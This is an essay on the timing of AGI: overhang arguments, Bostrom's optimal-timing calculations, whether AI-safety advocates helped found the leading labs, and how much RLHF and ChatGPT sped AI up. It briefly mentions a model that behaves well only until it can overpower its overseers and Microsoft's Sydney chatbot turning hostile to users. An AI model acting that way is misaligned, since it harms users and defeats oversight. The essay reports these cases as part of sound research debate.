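Defenders of the overhang argument reply that a realistic pause would cap only the largest training runs. Companies would still buy chips to run their existing models, and researchers would still improve algorithms on smaller ones. The land speed record supports this reply, because demand from aircraft kept jet engines improving during the pause in record-setting. A cap on training runs could therefore leave a large overhang, while a halt that included chip production would leave a much smaller one. Byrnes thinks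 the world already has more than enough hardware for AGI once someone knows how to build it. If he is right, further delay adds little to the danger from an overhang.

Lovely pointed out in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* that OpenAI's chief executive was trying to expand the supply of chips, which would make the transition to AGI more dangerous by the company's own reasoning of February 2023. Even if labs use the chips as soon as factories make them, so that no overhang builds up, the extra chips bring AGI forward, and any later pause starts with more hardware in the world.

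OpenAI has been more consistent about slowing down in the late stages of AI development. Its 2023 post said that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical points. Its later statement, *AI progress and recommendations*, says that safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as AI gets closer to improving itself.

### Would later developers be less careful?

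OpenAI's other reason for preferring short timelines was easier coordination. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* noted in 2023 that only a handful of labs were at the frontier, all Western, and that most accepted that AI could be dangerous. With more time, staff might leave to start rival companies, Chinese labs might catch up, and cheaper hardware might let small teams with no safety staff compete. But later developers could be more careful if awareness of the risks grew.

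Mia's guesses for Forethought imply that each month of delay between 2027 and 2035 raises China's chance of a decisive advantage by about 0.2 percentage points. McAleese's estimate of the benefit of delay, one point a year, is about 0.08 points a month. The change of leader would cancel that benefit if a decisive Chinese advantage were worse than the alternative by about 40% of the gap between a good outcome and a catastrophe. Some people believe it would be that bad, while others think the two countries' labs are about equally dangerous.

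### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from the 170,000 people who die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. The patient may benefit from waiting for a better surgeon, but not from waiting too long.

His analysis is person-affecting: it counts only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise this to about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives people more expected years of life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

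Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. At 10% a year, for example, a risk of 50% falls to 45% after the first year. These are some of the waiting times that maximise expected years of life:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
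| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the 10% row, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about 2 percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die during that year, and each of them would have had an 81% chance of surviving the launch, so the wait would also lose about 2 points. Waiting any longer would lose more than it gains.

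Some of the results are sensitive to the assumptions. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately. If people discount future years of life by 3% a year, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best choice is again to launch immediately.

In the more realistic version, safety research speeds up once an AGI-capable system exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. Bostrom calls this a "safety windfall". In one scenario, AGI is five years away and risk falls by 5% a year until then. It then falls at an annual rate of 70% for about three and a half months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. With a starting risk of 50%, the best pause before launch is 1.3 years.

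If people could also choose when AGI becomes available, they would do best to skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years. With a starting risk of 80%, they would do better to keep the five years and then pause for 2.2 more. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that the analysis alone does not support any particular policy, because a badly designed pause could become permanent or push development into secret or military projects.

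Bostrom and Byrnes disagree less than it seems. Bostrom accepts that the skipped years would have made AI safer, but he recommends skipping them because people would die during the wait. Byrnes leaves those deaths out.

### If future generations count

In Bostrom's model, a 20% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 20% of people. Anyone who also wants humanity to continue will think the risk of extinction is far worse. Bostrom notes that when future people are counted, even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk, as he argued in 2003.

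Someone who cares only about humanity's survival should compare the benefit of waiting with the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity, not with the 2.5% of people who die each year. On McAleese's figures, that chance is roughly 0.08% a year. Using it in Bostrom's model, with a starting AI risk of 20% that safety progress cuts by 10% a year, raises the best wait from eight months to roughly 30 years, by which time the risk from AI is below 1%.

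In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström found the focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that the distant future matters enormously. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he was working out one part of a fuller view, not endorsing it as the whole truth. He added that governments in practice act more as if they cared about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live. The reader agreed that people care less about future generations, but thought this was very different from not minding if humanity dies out.

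Most people probably hold a view between these positions. Someone who gives even modest weight to humanity's survival will want to wait longer than the table suggests, but deaths during the delay are still a reason not to wait for decades.

### Would anyone use the extra time?

All these calculations assume that risk falls while people wait. Some critics of the safety community object that nobody has explained why going slower would lead to more care or better decisions. They make an exception for proposals to wait until people can raise human intelligence, because those proposals at least include a reason why the delay would help.

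*AI pause will likely backfire* predicts that alignment research would stall during a pause, as it did before large language models. Researchers then worked mostly from theory, and the essay argues that little of that work proved useful. One example is the "assistance game" programme that the computer scientist Stuart Russell began in 2016, which the essay says is now widely seen as mostly irrelevant to modern AI.

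Supporters of delay answer that they mainly want time for technical research, which accumulates even when institutions do not improve, but they disagree about how quickly. One thought that a decade of the best theoretical work had covered less than a tenth of what was needed, and gave a 25% chance of success even with a century to build up the field. Another was more hopeful, citing progress in understanding how neural networks learn. He noted that the field had probably spent less in 20 years than the physics laboratory CERN spends in one year (about €1.2 billion).

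The best reply to the history is that researchers no longer have to work from theory alone. A reader of Byrnes agreed that alignment research would eventually have run out of useful things to do if machine learning had been frozen for 50 years at its 2007 level, but thought the field was very far from that point in early 2023. Today's models are much more capable, so researchers would have more to study during a pause than they had then. How much they learned would still depend on whether findings from safe models apply to dangerous ones.

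The objection is stronger when it comes to restraint. If a delay slows every company equally, they are still racing when it ends, with the same reasons to cut corners. Researchers may find better methods in the extra time, but the delay does not make companies use them.

### Early months and late months

Published estimates of what a month is worth are scarce, and all of them are guesses. McAleese's figure comes to about 0.08 percentage points a month. Another, in which the chance of success rises from almost nothing to 25% over a century, averages about 0.02. Neither estimate gives different values for early and late months.

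Bostrom's scenario can be used to estimate the difference, although its rates are assumptions. Suppose the risk starts at 50%, AGI becomes available after five years, and developers then pause for 1.3 years. They launch with a risk of about 20%. Taking one month away from a given period raises that final risk as follows:

| Period that loses a month | Assumed yearly fall in risk | Rise in final risk |
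|---|---|---|
| The five years before AGI | 5% | 0.09 points |
| The first three and a half months after AGI | 70% | 2.1 points |
| The following year | 25% | 0.5 points |

An early month is worth almost the same as in the earlier illustrations, but a month just after AGI becomes available is worth more than 20 times as much. The researcher in the first illustration, who broke even at about three days, would break even at about three and a half hours if her work shortened the most productive part of the final pause. The difference between early and late months would be smaller if Byrnes is right that much of the work can't go faster at the end.

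An action's effect on the final pause can therefore matter more than its effect on the arrival date. A new competitor might bring AGI forward by only a few weeks but leave the leading lab afraid to pause at all. If rivalry would otherwise limit the pause to a few weeks, each extra day of pause makes up for about 23 days lost earlier. If the AI Futures Project is right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, there are few early months left.

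## Did fear of AI help to create the leading labs, and how much sooner did AI advance?

Some members of the safety community believe that it has already brought transformative AI years closer by helping to create the labs that now lead the field. DeepMind began in London in 2010, and OpenAI and Anthropic followed in San Francisco in 2015 and 2021. Witnesses and documents support much of each founding story, but we can only guess what would have happened in each case without the people who were worried about AI.

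### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, a chess prodigy turned game designer, had wanted to build AI since his teens. He founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg, who had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. Legg already knew Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had once wanted to hasten superintelligence but had come to fear it. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute, organised the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who took superintelligence seriously. The investor Peter Thiel supported Yudkowsky's work.

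Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) tells DeepMind's history through Hassabis. In the book's account of the first investment, as retold in a *Book Review* in the newsletter Millicosm, Legg took Hassabis to the summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. The journalist Keach Hagey, in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, also credits Yudkowsky with helping to make the connection and says he inspired one of DeepMind's founders. Alton, in *The end is nigh*, says only that Yudkowsky played a role.

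Mallaby didn't mention Yudkowsky when he told the story at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. In that version, Hassabis met Thiel at the conference and got his attention by talking about the balance between the bishop and the knight, since Thiel was a strong chess player too. Thiel invited him home the next day, heard the pitch for the company and paid $2 million for half of it.

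Both versions can be true. But if Hassabis was going to be at the same summit as Thiel anyway, he might have reached him without the introduction, though doing so without the summit would have been harder. Even so, fear of AI played only an indirect part, because the summit attracted enthusiasts as well as people worried about AI, and Thiel liked the investment partly because so few people agreed with it.

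The weakest part of the argument is the claim that nobody else would have funded Hassabis. Mallaby says he had "no plan B" because no other investor was crazy enough to back an AI company whose first product was clearly more than a decade away. This is a historian's plausible judgement rather than a record of other investors turning Hassabis down.

The shortage of money also ended quite soon. By late 2012 Thiel had decided against investing more because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream for him, according to a *Book review* on LessWrong. That year AlexNet, a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory in Toronto, did so well at recognising images that companies began competing for AI researchers. Google, Facebook and Elon Musk all tried to buy DeepMind, and Google bought it in early 2014 for £400 million. If Thiel had refused to invest in 2010, Hassabis might have had to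 wait about three years for another investor.

### OpenAI

Musk met Hassabis because Thiel had funded them both. In Mallaby's telling, Musk said that a colony on Mars would keep humanity safe if anything went wrong on Earth, and Hassabis replied that an AI could build its own rocket and follow him there. After a long silence, Musk said he wanted to work on AI too. He bought a small stake in DeepMind and boasted about it to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, which may have prompted Google's bid for the company. Musk's own bid failed, partly because he had no serious computing power.

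Hassabis wanted outside oversight of DeepMind's work, so he invited Musk to join a safety board. The board met at SpaceX, where Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans. Both then helped to start OpenAI, and Hassabis felt they had used what they heard to double-cross him. If he was right, a meeting meant to make AI safer helped to create DeepMind's first big rival.

The lawsuit Musk brought against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026, produced more evidence about motives. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk testified about a 2015 meeting at which Page predicted that AI would bring utopia and called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Musk told the jury that OpenAI exists because of that remark. OpenAI's lawyer said Musk had simply lost a power struggle.

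Each side had a reason to tell the story of OpenAI's founding in its own way. Musk was accusing the company of abandoning a charitable mission, so describing the founding as noble helped his case. The jury found that he had sued too late (Axios, *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*) and never decided who was right.

The founders' writing from the time is better evidence than their later recollections in court. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, worried in a 2015 blog post that a superintelligence might choose to discard the human species, according to the NonZero Newsletter. In emails from the founding period, which Mallaby has read, the founders told one another that Google was not virtuous and that Ilya Sutskever, a leading Google researcher, agreed and would join them. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes a 2018 email in which Musk wrote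 that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough to compete with Google and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately". He also wrote that OpenAI would never be a "serious counterweight" to DeepMind, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

The documents leave little doubt that the founders wanted to stop Google from controlling AI, but they are less clear about why. The founders may have feared that AI would escape everyone's control, that Google would control it, or simply that Google would win. Only the first of these fears came mainly from the safety community. If ordinary rivalry was enough of a motive, someone would have started a competitor to DeepMind even if nobody had written about AI killing everyone.

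Without Musk, OpenAI might have had less money to compete with. He put $38 million into it in its first years, according to KTVU's *Live updates* on the trial. Altman had reason to play down Musk's role, but still called him a "critical contributor" in testimony quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

### Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

People who think the safety community sped up AI often cite Altman's tweet of 3 February 2023, in which he wrote that Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reproduces the whole tweet. Altman's reasons were that Yudkowsky had interested "many of us" in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and "was critical in the decision to start openai".

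Hagey and Mallaby support the part about DeepMind. On OpenAI, Altman is a good witness to his own reasons, but he wasn't the only founder, and Musk credited Page. Yudkowsky had written two months earlier that, as far as he could remember, he and Altman had never met, so any influence probably came through his writing or other people. Hagey, for example, writes that conversations between Thiel and Altman about DeepMind's progress contributed to the idea of OpenAI.

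Altman was also teasing a critic who had spent years warning against companies like his, and he gave the ranking as his opinion ("IMO"). The tweet is decent evidence that Yudkowsky influenced the founding of OpenAI, but we can't use it to estimate how much sooner AGI would come, because Altman didn't say.

### Anthropic

Anthropic is the simplest case. Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020 with several colleagues, including his sister Daniela. They founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted a lab that took safety more seriously. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded research on AI risk, led its first big funding round. Even a reader who was unsure whether the safety community had substantially helped to found DeepMind and OpenAI thought it definitely had with Anthropic.

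Yet Anthropic is the lab whose founding matters least to when the race began. OpenAI had already released GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors, in 2020, and Google was already in the field. How much Anthropic sped up AI afterwards is a separate question. DeepMind's founding matters more, because hardly anyone else was funding such work at the time, but the safety community's role in it is harder to prove.

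In another split, Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence. *Time* magazine described it as at least the third AI company, after OpenAI and Anthropic, that industry insiders had founded on a belief about building superintelligence (quoted in University of Toronto, 2024).

### Guesses from six months to forty years

In early 2023 the organisers of a shared office for alignment researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area decided to close it, partly because they had begun to doubt that the community it served was doing good. One of them wrote that the community and its ideas had played "a pretty substantial role" in founding all three labs and had quite a large effect on timelines. Readers on LessWrong then tried to work out how large that effect was.

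One person had come away from an earlier conversation thinking the claimed speed-up was more than a decade, rather than 6 to 48 months. Another was very angry about what had happened and put the speed-up at around five years "in expectation" (on average over all the possibilities). A third was surprised to see a figure as low as five years, having thought people had 10 to 40 years in mind. A fourth gave only a 3% chance that the community had sped AI up by more than a decade.

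These estimates differ less than they appear to. The reader who mentioned the range of 10 to 40 years was giving an impression of what other people believed, and offered no argument for it. The other two estimates are compatible, since someone can expect five years on average and still think more than ten is very unlikely. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, a speed-up of 10 to 40 years would mean it would otherwise have happened between 2037 and 2067.

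One participant doubted the high figures because hardware was improving. Unless chips had stopped getting better, they argued, computing would have become so cheap that within a decade someone would have tried what the labs were doing in 2023 anyway. That limits the speed-up to about ten years but doesn't narrow it further.

### Why a ten-year head start might save less than four years

The most careful argument in the discussion came from a reader who had worked on "somewhat fringe" AI projects for fun before moving to safety research. Suppose that worried people did cause serious work on AGI to begin ten years early. The reader still expected a world without them to reach AGI less than 48 months after ours, for these reasons:

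1. Video games and other large industries would have paid for better chips anyway. By 2023 shops would still have sold a graphics card roughly as good as the best real one, though probably with less circuitry designed for AI.
2. As computing gets cheaper, more people can afford to train a large model to see what happens. Sooner or later one of them gets a striking result and persuades investors.
3. The latecomers start with much better hardware than the pioneers had, so they can repeat years of progress very quickly.
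4. They still need time for engineering, during which one or two more generations of chips arrive. That takes less than four years.

The reader also doubted that the head start was as long as ten years.

Step 3 works only if most of the pioneers' progress came from trying things on faster machines, rather than from a long chain of ideas in which someone had to understand each one before anyone could have the next. The reader saw little sign of such a chain. Researchers had often just tried things until something worked, and several designs other than the transformer, the design behind today's language models, might have done about as well.

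In a simple model, how much an early start speeds up AGI depends on how many years of research must be done in sequence, however many people join in. Suppose, for illustration, that work on AGI started in 2010 and would otherwise have started in 2020, and that hardware becomes good enough in 2027 either way. AGI then arrives in 2027 or when the sequence of research is finished, whichever is later.

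| Research that must happen in order | Arrival after a 2010 start | Arrival after a 2020 start | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2027 | 2027 | none |
| 9 years | 2027 | 2029 | 2 years |
| 11 years | 2027 | 2031 | 4 years |
| 17 years | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years |

In this model, the reader's figure of less than four years holds only if the sequence is shorter than 11 years. Someone who thinks the field needed every year from 2010 to 2027 should accept the full ten years.

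The model also uses the reader's assumption that chips would improve at the same pace without the labs. That was reasonable for the early 2010s, when gamers bought most of the relevant chips, but it is much less reasonable now that AI is one of the main markets for advanced chips. If lower demand without the labs delayed good enough hardware until 2029, the speed-up in the first row would be two years instead of none, and the other rows would stay the same.

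There is some evidence that latecomers catch up fast, but it supports step 3 less than it seems to, because these latecomers had pioneers to follow. After OpenAI took the lead in chatbots, Google merged its two AI laboratories and, by Mallaby's count, overtook OpenAI in two and a half years. The Chinese company DeepSeek produced a very strong model in early 2025 with less computing power than its American rivals. Both companies already knew that large language models worked, roughly how to build them and that customers wanted them, and a latecomer in a world without pioneers would have known none of this.

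### Was it worth the price?

McAleese guesses that a year of alignment research lowers risk by one percentage point. If that is about right, speeding up AI by five years would have raised risk by about five points, and speeding it up by six months would have raised it by about half a point. The safety community must have lowered risk by more than that in other ways to have done more good than harm.

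Some members of the AI safety community think it gained something in return for the lost time. The reader who had expected to hear 10 to 40 years would not have given up LessWrong's whole history, including its explanation of the alignment problem, for five more years. This reader guessed that without the forum, people would have put about a hundredth as much direct effort into the problem. The reader who made the hardware argument expected that a world without the early labs would be even less concerned with safety. On that view, the community lost a few years and got several leading labs that at least claim to care about safety, and it is hard to be confident that this was a bad trade. Another person had expected AGI to come from finance or a purely commercial technology company, and considered the actual leaders a clear improvement.

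If the hardware argument is right, starting early also did less harm, because labs that started later would have had a large hardware overhang and so less time in the final stage before transformative AI. If months in that stage are worth much more than earlier ones, a world that started ten years later and finished three years later might have gained very little.

But the hundredfold figure is a guess by someone who helped to revive the forum, and people who have spent years on a project are poor judges of whether it was needed. The organisers who closed the office had invested as much and were far less sure.

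### Would AI have followed the same course anyway?

The founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate all work, argued in a 2025 essay that people have little choice about which technologies appear, including AI. They said an invention arrives soon after the things it depends on, and competition then pushes everyone to adopt it. If they are right, Yudkowsky, Thiel and Musk influenced who built AI but had little effect on when it was built.

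The best evidence for this view is simultaneous invention. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. Ten years later, Charles Hall in Ohio and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same cheap way to make aluminium. If only one of them had discovered it, the world would still have had cheap aluminium at about the same time.

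Hall, however, did his experiments in a woodshed and needed little money. Technologies that need a great deal of money before anyone knows whether they will work can wait a long time for a backer. The land speed record, for instance, rose only once between 1939 and 1963, in 1947, even though jet engines were improving throughout. Famous simultaneous inventions are also a biased sample, because nobody keeps a list of inventions that were possible for twenty years before anyone tried to make them. And even if the Mechanize founders are right that AGI was always coming, its arrival date could still have varied by a decade, and the date is what matters here.

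People who think AI would have gone much the same way without the safety community point to researchers who didn't need its influence. One participant in the 2023 discussion listed Hinton, Sutskever, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Hassabis as people who would have worked on AI without LessWrong. This is a strong argument, since neither AlexNet, which came from Hinton's laboratory, nor the transformer, which came from Google, depended on anyone's fear of superintelligence. Fear didn't easily deter Hinton either. When Bostrom asked why he did the research if he expected political systems to use it to terrorise people, Hinton replied that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

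The list shows that the research would have continued, but not that anyone would have funded turning it into general AI so soon. In a Bloomberg Businessweek interview reported by Fortune (2025), Altman said it was impossible to overstate how far outside the mainstream AGI was in 2014, and recalled that pursuing it could ruin a career. He has an interest in sounding like a pioneer, and Thiel's 2012 complaint suggests otherwise. They were probably talking about different things. By 2014 large companies were competing to hire people who could train neural networks, but few of those companies were aiming at general intelligence.

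Microsoft's testimony is harder to dismiss. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told the jury that most people at the company were very sceptical when it was deciding whether to invest in OpenAI. OpenAI wanted giant data centres, on the theory that more data and computing would make its systems far more powerful. DeepMind, which had more money and scientists, underestimated that theory in about 2019 and fell behind. So for a year or two, the case for spending billions on scale depended heavily on one lab whose founders believed in AGI before there was much evidence for it.

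But Microsoft also wanted a way to compete with Google, and Google had the transformer, the chips and the cash to try scaling, so someone would have done it eventually. I think the delay would more likely have been a few years than ten. The roughly three years that DeepMind might have lost in 2010 can't simply be added to this delay, because a lab that started late would have made up some of that time. A total speed-up of between several months and about five years fits this evidence better than zero or more than a decade.

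### What evidence would narrow the range?

Nobody can settle this question by comparison, because no separate AI industry developed without exposure to the safety community's ideas. Chinese labs come closest, but they read American papers and copied American successes. The foundings of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are not independent cases either, since OpenAI was a response to DeepMind and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

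Old forecasts are limited evidence of how much the new labs sped up AI. The expert survey that Ord used in 2014 gave a median date of 2040 for human-level AI, and many forecasters now expect it more than ten years earlier. The new labs may have sped up progress, or the experts may have overestimated the difficulty. DeepMind already existed when the experts answered, so their forecasts may have accounted for part of its effect.

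Records of who turned DeepMind down between 2010 and 2012, and why, would show whether Thiel was replaceable. Historians could also collect technologies that were feasible but expensive, including ones that never became famous, and measure how long each went without a serious backer. For the sequence of ideas, they could study discoveries that two AI teams made separately before either had published. If the two discoveries in each pair usually came within months of each other, progress probably did not depend on rare insights.

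The most informative documents may be Google's plans from 2018 to 2020. If its managers were already preparing to train a language model on the scale of GPT-3, OpenAI's bet on scale probably brought AI forward by months. If they had considered the idea and rejected it, OpenAI could have brought AI forward by years.

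## Does alignment research itself speed AI up?

Alignment research can speed AI up even when the researcher only wants to make it safer. A model that does what people ask is a better product, and a company with a better product earns more and attracts investors, who pay for the next, larger model. Competitors then hurry to catch up. Capabilities progress that comes as a by-product of safety work is called capability spillover. It can also happen more directly, when a discovery about how models work shows engineers how to build a stronger one.

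People argue most about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After pre-training, a language model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. To turn it into an assistant, engineers ask people to compare several of its answers and pick the best. They train a reward model to predict those choices, then adjust the language model by trial and error until the reward model scores its answers highly. The method appeals to alignment researchers because people can often recognise good behaviour even when they can't write a rule for it.

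### From safety research to ChatGPT

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Paul Christiano (2023) recounts the early history of RLHF, which he helped develop. He first wrote about the idea in 2015 and began working on it at OpenAI in 2017, where his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use feedback from real people instead of simulating it. A first attempt with language models that year did not look promising enough to scale up. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving finished a working version in 2019. Christiano then took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for products. He left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

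Christiano never thought RLHF would be enough. It can fail when people can't judge an answer, or when a model behaves well only until it can overpower its overseers. But most machine-learning researchers in 2017 thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in these deeper problems. Christiano wanted to get the simple method working so that people could study how it failed and move on to harder methods built from the same components.

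John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, described the later steps in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. OpenAI first sold models that followed instructions. It finished training GPT-3.5 in early 2022, and Schulman's team spent most of that year building a conversational assistant on top of it. The conversational format made the human raters' job easier, because people already had a sense of what a helpful robot should be like.

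OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Fortune (2023) reported that the launch set off a "code red" at Google, which released a test version of its own chatbot on 6 February.

### How many weeks was ChatGPT worth?

Christiano published his defence of RLHF two months after ChatGPT came out. He argued that RLHF had so far mattered little to companies' profits, and that others would have developed it once it did matter. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was "very confused" by this because he thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the much less famous GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment.

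Christiano found that figure unreasonable. He thought Habryka was crediting one event with so much that, if everyone treated the other big events the same way, the causes would add up to far more than the total change they were meant to explain. Habryka defended the estimate in steps:

1. The world would invest $200–500 billion in AI in 2023, counting what companies such as Google spend internally.
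2. Investment varies by about half from year to year, and about half of that variation depends on which products take off. Products therefore explain $50–125 billion.
3. For ChatGPT to be worth $10 billion, it would have to account for 8–20% of that amount. Habryka thought this was about right for the most successful AI product so far.
4. Much of the money would go to companies aiming directly at AGI, so each dollar would bring AGI forward perhaps three to five times as much as an average dollar spent on AI.
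5. There was also a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies.

He concluded that ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by 8 to 16 weeks on average.

Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he was happy to accept the $10 billion figure. He also corrected his own objection, because the variances of independent causes add. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred such causes could each shift it by $10 billion. But he drew a different conclusion about timing. An extra $10 billion would raise total investment by 2–5%, which he thought might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He guessed one to four weeks for the release as a whole, including its other effects.

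| | Habryka | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment because of ChatGPT | about $10 billion | accepts this, as 2–5% of the total |
| Effect of each extra dollar | 3–5 times the average | no adjustment |
| Speed-up from the investment alone | no separate figure | 1–2 weeks |
| Speed-up from the release as a whole | 8–16 weeks | 1–4 weeks |

Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by Habryka's factor of three to five gives three to ten weeks, so a good part of the gap comes from how directly the money was aimed at AGI. Most of the rest comes from Habryka's worry about the race. He thought Google and Microsoft were less careful than the labs then in the lead, and that AI would be much harder to regulate with both companies fully committed to it. One reader replied that big companies often welcome regulation because they can afford to comply and smaller competitors can't.

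At 0.1 percentage points a month, Habryka's estimate implies a loss of about 0.2 to 0.4 points, and Christiano's implies a loss of 0.02 to 0.09 points.

### Would ChatGPT have worked without RLHF?

These estimates are for ChatGPT, and alignment research accounts for only part of its success. Habryka attributed at least half of that success to RLHF. Christiano thought the chat interface and free access mattered much more than RLHF, because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought OpenAI could have had nearly the same success with supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good conversation.

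Comparing two OpenAI models gives a rough idea of how much RLHF helps. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that human reviewers had rated highest, and trained text-davinci-003 with full RLHF. Christiano saw a real but modest improvement in text-davinci-003. Another participant, who had tested text-davinci-002 in conversation, found ChatGPT clearly better. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, since OpenAI may also have changed the training data.

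In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, known as Sydney, that became notorious for its hostility to users. One writer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka argued on that basis that RLHF could determine whether a company can sell a product. Others thought Microsoft had instead done the training badly, because Sydney often repeated itself and earlier models without RLHF did not. One reader suggested that RLHF adds little to a model's good answers but prevents many of its bad ones. That would support Habryka's argument, since a large company is likely to hold back a chatbot that embarrasses it even if most of its answers are excellent.

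Schulman's account supports a position between the two. He told Patel that one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, but that someone could have come "pretty close" with several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers. This would have taken real work, and he described it as a bit more like reinforcement learning. So the best substitute for RLHF also relied on people correcting a model's behaviour, and a company that wanted a good chatbot could have arrived at it without any interest in alignment.

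If someone else would have done the same research anyway, doing it brings less benefit as well as less harm. Habryka complained that people had defended RLHF research to him by saying both that it would happen anyway and that it would not happen without them. Christiano answered that he had always expected someone to develop RLHF, and that the benefit was having it earlier so that researchers could start on the next problem. But he conceded that most of the follow-up work did not go well with models as weak as GPT-3. He had expected methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges, to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than those they turned out to need. Researchers could have worked on something else until stronger models arrived, so they gained less from the head start than he had hoped.

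### What investors did next

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives figures that neither man had. The figures include mergers, minority stakes, private funding and share offerings, but not companies' spending on their own research, so the report's definition is narrower than Habryka's.

| Year | Global corporate investment in AI |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $253 billion |
| 2023 | $201 billion |
| 2024 | $253 billion |
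| 2025 | $582 billion |

In the year they were arguing about, investment fell by $52 billion. A fall that large could easily have hidden an extra $10 billion, so it doesn't refute Habryka. The later boom was far bigger than the sum in dispute. In 2025, investors put in $10 billion about every six days.

Christiano had suggested a better question, which was how much investment ChatGPT brought forward and by how long. If it brought the whole boom forward by three months, it accounts for roughly $80 billion of the investment in 2025 alone. But if that is all it did, it can't have brought AGI forward by more than three months, however large the boom.

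There are two reasons to think the shift was about that long. First, Christiano expected GPT-4's release to make the public take notice if ChatGPT did not, and OpenAI released GPT-4 fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. Second, Google was building its own chatbot. According to NDTV, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that in a different world Google would probably have launched one "maybe a few months down the line", though it still had a lot of problems at the time. That estimate may be too short, because Pichai had reason to make Google sound close behind, and a cautious company can spend a long time fixing problems when no competitor is ahead of it.

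A limit of about fifteen weeks nearly matches the top of Habryka's range. The true figure is probably lower, because money is only one thing that determines when AGI arrives. It could be higher if ChatGPT made the boom larger as well as earlier, for example by starting a contest between Google and Microsoft that a quieter launch would have avoided. The limit applies to OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT, not to the invention of RLHF, because OpenAI also used its instruction-following methods on GPT-4.

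### The argument from shares

In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session held in spring 2021, well before ChatGPT, Christiano gave a general reason for thinking that alignment researchers need not worry much about their work speeding AI up. He said that even if he tried full-time to advance AI, which he wasn't doing, he would be a small part of that effort. He was a much larger part of the work that people would miss out on if AI arrived sooner. When someone asked him to imagine that his research had turned out to be bad for the world and explain why, he listed five possible reasons in rough order of plausibility, with crowding out better researchers first and hastening dangerous AI last.

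To see how strong the argument is, suppose that a year of work by the whole safety field raises the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point, as McAleese guessed. If one researcher does a thousandth of that work, she adds 0.001 points. Suppose also that 100,000 people work on capabilities, that a year of their work brings the arrival date 12 months closer, and that she speeds AI up as much as one of them does. If each month of earlier arrival lowers the chance of a good outcome by 0.1 points, the capabilities field lowers it by 1.2 points a year, and her share is 0.000012 points.

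0.001 ÷ 0.000012 ≈ 83

The researcher's work is therefore a net benefit unless her ideas speed AI up by more than about seven hours a year, which is about 83 times her share of the speed-up (about five minutes a year).

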